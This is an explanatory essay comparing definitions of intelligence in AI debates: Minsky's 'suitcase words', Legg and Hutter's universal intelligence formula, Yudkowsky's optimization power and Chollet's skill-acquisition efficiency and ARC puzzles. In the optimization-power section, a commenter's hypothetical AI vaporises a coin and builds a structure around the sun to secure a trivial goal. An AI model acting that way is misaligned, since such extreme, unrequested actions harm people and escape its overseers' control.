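# What "intelligence" means in arguments about AI: Minsky, Legg and Hutter, Chollet

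## Minsky's suitcase words and the seventy definitions of intelligence

"Intelligence" has no agreed definition in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers use the word for the ability to do a hard task, some for the ability to cope with many different tasks, and some for how easily a system learns a new task. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that the word covers many different mental processes and that people should stop looking for a single thing it names. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions, condensed them into one sentence and expressed that sentence mathematically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described intelligence as the power to achieve one of a small set of target outcomes among the many possible. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns.

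The choice of definition matters most in arguments. People making predictions about AI often use "intelligent" first to describe what a machine has done and then to say what it will be able to do. Their predictions follow only if the word means the same thing both times.

### One word in two senses

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example, a driver who reads the sign "Fine for parking here" and concludes that parking there is fine has equivocated, because the sign uses "fine" to mean a penalty.

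Equivocation is reasoning from one sense of a word to another. People often confuse it with vagueness and ambiguity. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest. "Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. Neither fault ruins an argument by itself, since a speaker can specify a height or use "bank" only for rivers. "Intelligence" is certainly vague, as it's unclear whether a crow is intelligent, and it is probably ambiguous, but neither fact shows that any particular argument about AI is bad.

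Two senses of "intelligence" cause most of the confusion. *Skill* is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. *Generality* is how wide a range of tasks or environments it can handle. A pocket calculator has enormous skill at arithmetic and almost no generality, while a ten-year-old child has far less skill at arithmetic but much more generality. Suppose someone argues that a program is intelligent because it beats every human at chess, and that it can therefore find its way through unfamiliar problems, as intelligent beings can. In this argument, "intelligent" means skill in the first step and generality in the second.

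In *The Society of Mind* (1985), a book of very short essays on how a mind could arise from many simple parts, Minsky gives a historical example of adult expertise being easier to program than what a child does with blocks. Smaill reprints the page as a student exercise in *Fundamentals of AI*. A program of 1956 solved hard problems in mathematical logic, and one of 1961 solved college-level calculus problems, but researchers could not build robots that saw and moved well enough to stack children's blocks into towers until the 1970s. Minsky's explanation was that neither expert program contained more than about a hundred facts, most of them much alike. A child with blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and has to keep track of what it is doing. Each kind of knowledge needs its own form of representation and its own skills for using it, so variety is far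 harder to program than quantity.

### Words as suitcases

Minsky called words like these "suitcase words". In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, an interview with the website Edge, Minsky (1998) described most of our words for the mind, including "consciousness", "learning" and "memory", as "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". He argued that people put many processes they cannot yet explain under one label. Because the processes share a label, people come to regard them as one *thing*, with no structure to analyse. They then look for a single explanation of that thing, and when they fail to find it, some conclude that it lies beyond science.

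Minsky also argued that a subject can resist explanation either because it is elementary, as gravity seemed to be before Einstein, or because it is so much more complicated than anyone imagined that nobody sees where to begin. He put consciousness in the second group and guessed that this suitcase word covers 40 or 50 different mechanisms. He thought "memory" covers perhaps dozens of phenomena, and he blamed psychologists' "Physics Envy" for the hope that a handful of laws would explain them all.

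Minsky uses the idea throughout *The Emotion Machine* (2006). Kearney (2006) reviewed the book for the *Harvard Crimson* and named "consciousness", "self" and "love" as "suitcase-like words" that it analyses. In *Falling in Love*, a draft chapter from the year before, Minsky (2005) observed that "love" covers a parent's attachment to a child, a patriot's allegiance and a mathematician's devotion to proofs. He called "emotion" a suitcase word as well.

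"Intelligence" gets much less attention in these drafts. In *Consciousness*, Minsky (2005) has an imaginary Logicist demand a definition of consciousness before the discussion continues. Minsky refuses, objecting that the Logicist assumes the word has a clear and definite meaning and that "strict definitions can make things worse" while our ideas are still unsure. He adds that the same is true of most everyday words about minds, such as "creativity" or "intelligence", and then returns to consciousness. He therefore extends his diagnosis to "intelligence" by analogy, without separating the word's different meanings.

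Minsky worked through his method for the word "consciousness". In his example, a woman called Joan is crossing a street on her way to deliver a report. She hears a sound, turns, sees a car coming, hesitates, and sprints across. Later she remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought of her if it had given way. Minsky lists what she did under 27 headings instead of asking how conscious she was of it. She reacted to a sound and recognised it as a car's, she imagined more than one future and chose between actions, she felt uneasy about being late, she put parts of this into words, she thought about her own recent thoughts, and she imagined what other people would think. Each of these needs its own explanation. Once they are explained, he adds, readers can decide which to count as "consciousness". For him, the main task is to design machines that do such things, "as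 opposed to define" the word.

Minsky's main complaint is that people mistake a collection for a single object, which is not yet an accusation of equivocation. But he saw that this mistake leads us to change meanings, writing that we are likely to "switch among different such feature-lists" whenever we use words of this kind. The switch is harder to notice than the driver's pun on "fine", which is obvious because a penalty has nothing to do with being acceptable. The items in a mental suitcase usually occur together in people, so a speaker who switches between them will seldom meet someone who has one without the other. In machines the items occur separately, as in the examples of the logic program and the toy blocks.

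### What Minsky himself meant by the word

Minsky did define "intelligence" when he needed to, and more than once. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he, John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon described the problem of AI in 1955 as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. In 1968 he gave a similar definition, which *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes: AI is the science of making machines capable of "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". *A brief history of AI* (2021) quotes it with "things" instead of "tasks" and "men" instead of "humans", but the meaning is the same.

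Chollet treats Minsky's 1968 sentence as the model of a view that considers only skill, meaning performance on particular tasks. That is a fair description of the research it encouraged. But the sentence defines a field, and it relies on whatever we already think "intelligence" means in people. It also doesn't imply that a machine is intelligent if it performs a task that requires intelligence in people. A child needs some intelligence to do long division, but on most views a calculator needs none.

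In *Intelligence*, a one-page essay in *The Society of Mind*, Minsky argues with a Critic who wants the word defined. He replies that in this book it means what people usually mean by it, "the ability to solve hard problems". The Critic points out that coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids. Minsky answers that the animals only exploit procedures that evolution built into them and solve no problems themselves, just as no bird ever discovered how to fly. The Critic then says that evolution must be intelligent. Minsky disagrees, because people also use the word to stress swiftness and efficiency, and evolution is too slow. His replies add two conditions to the ability to solve hard problems, that the solver work out the answer for itself and that it do so quickly. Minsky is open about the fact that he is describing how people use an "old, vague word", and that usage has no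 clear boundary.

Minsky then makes the page's best-known remark: "'Intelligence' is our name for whichever of those processes we don't yet understand." He compares the concept to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which vanish as soon as someone explores them. The remark fits people's habit of no longer applying the word to whatever machines have mastered. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he writes more bluntly that the word often expresses a "myth" that some single entity accounts for the quality of a person's reasoning. He prefers to use it for all the mental skills that we admire at a given moment but do not yet understand. He also calls "learning" an "omnibus" word and "memory" an "omnibus" term there, which is plainly the same idea as his later "suitcase" words. So Minsky had already argued in 1985 that "intelligence" does not name one thing, a point the 2005 drafts make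 only in passing.

These definitions disagree because the first describes the solver and the second describes what we know about it. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, the 1961 calculus program had some, however well we understand its code. If the word is a name for processes we do not understand, the program's author, who understood how it worked, had good reason to deny that it was intelligent from the day it first ran. Minsky does not equivocate, because none of his conclusions depends on treating the definitions as the same, but a reader who quoted both in one argument easily could.

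### Seventy-one entries and one sentence

Legg and Hutter (2007), by contrast, argued in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* that many of the definitions, "suitably interpreted", amount to the same thing in different words. They quoted the psychologist Robert Sternberg's joke that there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked for one, but they rejected as "too strong" the pessimism of people who had concluded that intelligence can be described roughly but never fully defined.

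Legg and Hutter's list has 71 entries: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. It includes Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" and their own definition.

The qualification "suitably interpreted" matters a great deal, because the entries give different results for the calculus program. It was intelligent by Minsky's definition. H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and a program that works from a fixed stock of facts acquires none. P. Wang requires a system to adapt "with insufficient knowledge and resources", a condition the program hardly meets, since it already has the rules it needs. Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, so the program would count as intelligent in a university but might not elsewhere. E. Boring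 held that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, so the program would have to be tested first. Hans Eysenck would have asked which intelligence was meant, since he separated the brain's biology, its expression in everyday behaviour and the score on a test. A. Anastasi denied that intelligence is a single ability and described it as a composite of the functions a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture.

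Legg and Hutter drew three common features from the whole list of definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because they consider both implicit. An agent without them would not succeed in a wide range of environments.

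A count of two words in the collection shows where the sentence comes from.

| Source of the definitions | Entries | Entries with the word "goal" | Entries with "learn" in some form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, encyclopedias, groups | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 2 | 5 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 9 | 2 |

The count is crude, since some psychologists write of an "end in view" or of acting "purposefully", and many entries refer to adapting where others refer to learning. Even so, the summary's central term, "goals", comes from the AI researchers, and learning, which dictionaries mention most often, is missing. Legg and Hutter can fairly say that learning is still implied as a means to success. For Woodrow, though, acquiring capacity is what intelligence *is*. An agent whose builders had equipped it in advance for a very wide range of environments would satisfy Legg and Hutter's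 definition without learning anything.

Other entries fit less well. Boring's doesn't mention an agent or a goal. L. M. Terman's is "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which a person could have without using. C. L. Burt wanted to exclude the effects of a child's zeal and industry, but measuring intelligence by achieved goals includes the effects of effort. R. M. and A. W. Yerkes called intelligence an "assemblage of functions", none of them completely known. That is very close to Minsky's position, yet Legg and Hutter offer the list containing it as evidence against pessimism.

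Overlap among definitions is also weaker evidence of a shared meaning than it seems. The *World Book Encyclopedia* defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment, while the *Wordsmyth* dictionary defines it as the capacity to learn, reason and understand. These two definitions share no wording, but the *AllWords Dictionary* definition overlaps with both because it includes reasoning, understanding and adapting to new situations. A collection of definitions can be linked in this way without all of them having one meaning in common. Nearly all the psychologists were describing humans, in whom learning, reasoning and getting what one wants tend to go together. That may be why several features do recur across definitions, and it gave the psychologists little need to say which feature the word meant.

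Legg and Hutter concede part of this, writing that it is difficult to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one. They recommend theirs as more concise, precise and general than its rivals. Presented this way, their definition mostly avoids conflict with Minsky. He denied that one mechanism lies behind the word, and their definition doesn't mention mechanisms. A car engine has hundreds of parts, but its power can be given as a single figure. An agent built from fifty unrelated processes could likewise have a single degree of success across environments. The psychologist A. Jensen, who called intelligence "a general factor that runs through all types of performance" in his entry, made a bolder claim about human beings. Only measurement can test that claim, so Minsky cannot refute it in advance by counting mechanisms. He can still say that knowing an engine's power does not tell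 anyone how to build one.

Minsky and Chollet disagree about whether intelligence is worth defining. Minsky thought that early definitions hold research back. Chollet gives the best reply, which is that researchers who decline to define intelligence still rely on an unstated definition. In AI, that definition has for decades been skill at tasks such as board games. His argument seems right for anyone who has to decide whether a machine has improved. Minsky's advice suits someone trying to find out how minds work, who can often do without the word.

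Legg and Hutter show that "intelligence" can be given a clear meaning that keeps much of what people have said about it, though they do not show that people meant this all along. Anyone who borrows their definition for an argument has to keep to it. Chollet splits the definition into "achieving goals", which is skill, and "in a wide range of environments", which is generality. Even someone who keeps to the definition can't tell from its wording alone whether an agent that does brilliantly in a few environments ranks above one that does passably in a great many. That depends on how much each environment counts, which Legg and Hutter specify in the mathematical version.

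## Intelligence as achieving goals: universal intelligence and optimization power

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their one-sentence definition into a formula that gives every possible agent a single number, its "universal intelligence".

### An agent, an environment and a reward

The formula starts from an *agent* and an *environment* that take turns. The agent chooses an *action*, and the environment returns an *observation*, which is what the agent perceives, and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent can be a program or a person pressing buttons, because the framework requires only a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on the history so far. The environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter express the agent's goal through rewards because a rat or a simple machine can't understand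 a task explained in words.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing one head earns an average of 50 cents a round, while always guessing two earns 25. If each coin landed heads 80% of the time, two heads would come up in 64% of rounds, and an intelligent player would notice and switch to guessing two.

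Scoring a whole game requires a way to add up rewards over time. Suppose a hasty agent gets 0.9 in every round, while a patient agent experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the hasty agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the patient agent leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. Legg and Hutter wanted "a single definition of machine intelligence, not a range of definitions", and they objected that someone has to choose the percentage and that any choice neglects tasks that need longer foresight.

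They restricted the environments instead, so that none can give a total reward of more than 1. The Two Coins Game exceeds this limit if it pays a dollar a round forever, but would stay within it if a correct guess paid half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. Always guessing one head would then earn 0.5 on average over the whole game. This expected total, written V(π, μ), is the value that agent π achieves in environment μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

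### Algorithmic complexity and the formula

Doing well in one game shows only skill at that game. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Their measure therefore includes every *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight.

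Simpler environments get more weight. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward people for following it. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using *algorithmic complexity*, or K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A sequence of a trillion random coin flips almost certainly has a very high K because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will reproduce it. The K of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program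 that describes it. K does not measure difficulty, since an intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which gives the formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of agent π. V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is how much that environment counts. We multiply these two numbers for each environment, and Σ means that we add up the results over all computable environments whose total reward stays within the limit.

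Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Value in the three environments, simplest first | Υ | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passable everywhere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.50 |
| Perfect in the simplest only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
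| Perfect in the most complex only | 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| Perfect in the two more complex | 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

The agent that masters only the simplest environment ranks first, ahead of the agent that copes with all three. With equal weights, the specialist would tie for last. Real environments need far longer programs than these, and the full sum has infinitely many terms, but the weights still determine how much an agent gains from generality.

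### How the measure ranks agents

Legg and Hutter compare simple agents by working out which regularities each could exploit, without calculating Υ for any agent. An agent that acts at random exploits none, so it ranks near the bottom. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess but badly in nearly all other environments, and chess has a small weight because it is fairly complex.

Legg and Hutter place a very basic learner above Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action in each situation, and it picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This learner fails in a game that rewards the agent only for changing its action from the previous round, because it doesn't remember what it last did. A version that remembers the last two rounds succeeds. Both versions do badly in a game with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings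 a small reward, climbing brings none, and sliding down afterwards brings sixteen times as much as resting. They mostly rest, while an agent that plans two steps ahead climbs.

In this sense, the machine that beat the world chess champion is less intelligent than a table of averages. That result is reasonable if "intelligent" means general, though it would sound absurd if the word meant skilled at chess. Legg and Hutter are unsure where humans would rank. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

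AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible Υ. It considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because it relies on K. AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for the measure, since Υ comes from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations.

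### Objections to the measure

No program can compute K for every object, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, and nobody can check for every possible pattern. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by running agents in a large sample of environments, with a substitute for K that also accounts for a program's running time. The C-Test, a set of letter puzzles that José Hernández-Orallo had already tried on people, uses such a substitute. Their reply is a good defence of the definition, but anyone who attributes high universal intelligence to an existing system is still estimating from a tiny fraction of the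 environments in the sum.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference in K is limited, because one machine can run another's programs by adding a translation program of fixed length. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 10-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the invented case, a machine that reversed the order of the three complexities would swap the scores of the agents that master a single environment, moving the first of them to last.

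Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be by constructing a reference machine that gives enormous weight to one peculiar environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on this machine keeps to the policy unless its prospects are already close to zero. While it does so, it cannot discover that departing would go unpunished. If the policy is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the lowest possible Υ when measured with an ordinary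 reference machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

One could exclude such contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter agree are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to pick out natural machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, but the solution he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a short translation program to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that Υ is "entirely subjective". That is too strong for everyday comparisons, because their machines are built to cause trouble and the theorems do not show that rankings vary much among ordinary ones. But the formula gives each agent a single number only after someone chooses a machine, and Legg and Hutter had rejected this kind of free parameter when they dealt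 with delayed rewards. Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a different kind of objection. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a giant table. The machine seems to have no intelligence, even though its behaviour is perfect. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an "unfeasibly gigantic look-up table", so long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that if rewards in the distant future count for very little, a table that stores AIXI's actions for enough early rounds can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. Legg and Hutter's answer is consistent, but Υ depends only on what a system does, while many people use "intelligence" to mean something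 that depends on how the system arrives at its answers.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) dispute the appeal to Occam's razor. They welcome defining intelligence as good decision-making across many environments, but they consider "simplicity" a vague word and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They add that arguments for simplicity in machine learning rest on practical grounds, such as how accurate predictions are on new data, and do not assume that the truth is simple. They also note that the universe contains both simple things, such as elementary particles, and complex things made from them, such as planets and galaxies.

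K is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, which answers the complaint about vagueness. The point about galaxies is also weak, because a galaxy that developed from a simple beginning under short laws could have a low K however intricate it looked. The main complaint is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter treat the weights as probabilities, and they defend this mostly by saying that people generally consider Occam's razor rational.

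The measure needs unequal weights, however. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Bruce Edmonds argued from this that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments equally. Hibbard proved a similar no-free-lunch result for a finite version of their measure. So critics who reject the preference for simplicity need to propose some other unequal weighting, or the measure will rank no agent as more generally intelligent than any other.

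### Optimization power

Yudkowsky also treats intelligence as success at reaching goals, but he starts from a single outcome and works out how hard it would be to get one as good by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs two things for the calculation. One is the agent's *preference ordering*, a ranking of all the possible outcomes from best to worst. The other is a way of measuring the space of outcomes, which in the simplest case means counting them. Optimization power, in bits, is then:

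log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and an agent brings about its eighth favourite. Eight outcomes are at least that good, and 1,024 divided by 8 is 128, or 2⁷, so the agent has exerted 7 bits of optimization power. Its favourite outcome would have required 10 bits. Each additional bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved.

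Calculating optimization power depends on knowing what the agent wants. Any sequence of 30 coin flips is a one-in-a-billion success for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore says that we should attribute goals to a system only if doing so helps us predict it and no simpler description works as well. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without adding that it wants to. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal to compare practical methods with.

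Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he did not equate it with these bits. "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work, while a human who watches them can learn to do both. He included "efficient" because of cases like evolution, which has hit extraordinarily small targets but took billions of years and vast numbers of trials. Minsky had refused to call evolution intelligent for a similar reason, its slowness. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, we get from optimization power to intelligence by dividing by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into making the system.

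The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the original post that the definition did not yet distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then achieve far more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Dividing by resources is meant to solve this, since the money counts as a resource.

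In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a reply to Hanson from the same week, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing optimization power by resources was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the division rates them equal, yet the second is probably much better designed. It's also unclear how to add up resources as different as memories and computing time. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for ranking minds that have the same resources. Such a ranking would put Einstein above the village idiot, because Einstein would presumably do more with the same bank account, but it couldn't compare a person with a data centre, because their resources differ.

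A commenter called Toby objected to measuring optimization power in bits. He compared a program that must output ten million identical binary digits with one that must output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences meet the first requirement, so meeting it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. Far more sequences are pleasant songs, so writing one takes fewer bits, although it is obviously harder. Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digit seems easy only because we immediately think of a short program that prints it. It would be the harder task for someone who tried sequences at random and learned only whether each was right. Another commenter, under the later post, pointed out that the repeated digit would still be easier with graded feedback. Yudkowsky's reply preserves his definition, but in making it he concedes that optimization power measures how rare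 a result is, not how much thought it takes. A string of ten million zeros has a very low K, but producing it on purpose still counts for almost ten million bits.

The number of bits also depends on how finely an agent's preferences divide up the outcomes. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. It can exert no more than about one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the sun to power its search for any sign of a mistake. Υ does not limit the value of a success in this way, because the environment sets the reward.

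The measures also differ in how they treat breadth and efficiency. Υ covers every computable environment by definition, while Yudkowsky adds breadth in words and gives no formula for combining domains. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They do want efficient algorithms, but as a separate aim. The giant look-up table could therefore have a very high Υ, while Yudkowsky would rate it lower because of its size and the work that went into filling it. Similarly, a company that slightly improves a program's results by running it on ten times as many chips may raise the program's universal intelligence while making it less intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition.

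## Intelligence as efficient learning: Chollet's measure

Chollet's measure penalizes a system for the information it uses, whereas Yudkowsky penalized the use of computing power and other resources. In 2019, Chollet objected that developers can "buy" skill at a task by giving a system unlimited training data or unlimited *priors*, the relevant information it has before it starts learning the task. He argued that a system can reach any level of skill in these ways without getting better at handling anything new.

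### Buying skill

Suppose an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying a reply to every question users are likely to ask. Nobody expects this chatbot to answer other questions. Similarly, an engineer might study one kind of IQ-test problem and write a program that solves it. The engineer needed intelligence to work out the solution, but the program only records it. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

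Training data can have the same effect. Chollet's example is a program that stores situations from a game in a lookup table, each with a good action. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and returns its action. This is a simple kind of learning, because the program can handle new situations if they are close enough to stored ones. Developers can generate unlimited data for any video game, so they can fill the table densely enough to "solve" the game. But the program is no better than before at anything that differs much from its data.

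Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 worked much like this table. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet allowed that later networks might generalise better, but he thought winning more games could not show that they did.

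### What skill at chess shows

In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what chess players do, including planning, searching, remembering and learning from books. Researchers assumed that a chess program would need these general abilities. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov without most of them, and its builders learned little about human thought.

Chollet argues that chess requires general abilities only in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the ability they used to learn it would have let them learn many other things. We can therefore infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, but not from the skill of a machine built for chess, which didn't learn the game as a person does. Chollet concludes that no skill by itself demonstrates intelligence except skill at learning a broad range of new tasks.

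Chollet uses this to explain the "AI effect", a pattern that Pamela McCorduck described in her history of AI. Each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that "that's not thinking". AI researchers often complain that these critics move the goalposts. Chollet thinks the complaint confuses a process with its product. The researchers used intelligence to produce the checkers program.

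In his interview with Edge, Minsky described a similar pattern, which he called a "receding horizon" in philosophy and AI. He said that whenever researchers in these fields solve a problem, a more practical profession such as engineering takes it over, and people forget who solved it. His earlier remark that "intelligence" names whatever processes we don't yet understand conflicts with Chollet's explanation in at least one case. A machine could start with no knowledge of chess, become good after a few dozen games, and work in a way that we fully understand. By Minsky's remark, we should stop calling this machine intelligent, but Chollet would have no reason to.

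### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill at new tasks a system gains from a given amount of priors and experience. He separates the *intelligent system*, which learns, from the *skill program* that it produces. For example, a training algorithm that can learn many games is an intelligent system, and the finished network that plays one of them is a skill program. His formula scores the learner:

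I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

I is the system's intelligence over a *scope*, a chosen set of tasks. For each task, ω is how much we value success, and θ is the skill level we require. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability that the system gets that training. Σ means we add up the results for all such courses, so a system that reaches the required level only half the time loses about half its score. GD is the task's *generalization difficulty*, P is the system's priors, and E is its experience.

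GD, P and E all depend on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Suppose the shortest program with the required skill is 1,000 bits long. If the untrained system already contains information that saves 100 of those bits, its priors (P) are 0.1. If it then receives 400 bits of new, relevant information, its experience (E) is 0.4. Information counts as new until the system has absorbed it, so repeating a lesson adds to the experience of a slow learner but not to that of a fast learner that has already absorbed it.

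Generalization difficulty (GD) measures how far the training falls short of what the system will need later. Chollet gives an example with points on a line, each labelled true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. To calculate GD, we start with the untrained system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training, and count the extra bits needed to produce the solution. If the solution is 1,000 bits long and we need 500 extra bits, GD is 0.5.

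Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution "explained" by the training program and the initial system, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. He must mean the formula, because he says that a task has zero difficulty when the shortest training program already works.

The following invented example has one task, with its value and the required skill both set to 1. Each system always reaches that skill.

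| System | GD | Priors | Experience | Chollet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

All three end up equally skilled. The built-in program scores 0 because it has nothing left to work out.

### The same systems under both measures

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments, would rank the built-in program first, because the program performs perfectly from the first round while the learners lose rewards as they practise. The fast learner would normally come second, because it loses fewer. The two measures therefore rank the learners in the same order but disagree about the built-in program, which would still score 0 on Chollet's formula even if its builders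 had supplied solutions for a huge range of environments.

An adult can do more than a child in most environments, and so has more universal intelligence. Chollet's measure depends on what each knew beforehand. Suppose both learn a new card game to the same level, and we count everything they already know about such games as priors. The adult has priors of 0.4 and needs 0.1 of experience, while the child has priors of 0.1 and needs 0.4. The adult needs less experience, but priors and experience add up to 0.5 for both. The game's generalization difficulty takes into account what the learner already knows, so it is probably lower for the adult, and the child may well score higher. People use "intelligent" in both ways, as when they call a girl bright for her age but still expect her parents to handle harder tasks.

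Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that definitions based on performance and definitions based on learning efficiency measure different quantities. These examples support that view. More evidence about the built-in program would not settle whether it is intelligent, because everyone already agrees about what it can do.

Chollet's formula leaves out computing power. Running a learner on more chips would not lower its score, and would raise it if the learner then needed less experience. Chollet suggests adding computation, time, energy or risk where they matter, but considers efficient use of information the most useful target for research.

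### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks is a puzzle with coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of an input grid and the output that an unstated rule produces from it, then has to produce the output for a new input. In one task, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Test-takers draw the whole output grid themselves, including choosing its size, and have three attempts to get every square right.

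Chollet designed the test to make it hard to score well through prior preparation. Each task is unique, and he kept 200 of them private so that developers could not build in the answers. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes as abilities that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. It includes expecting objects to hold together and persist, recognising that agents pursue goals, counting, and basic geometry.

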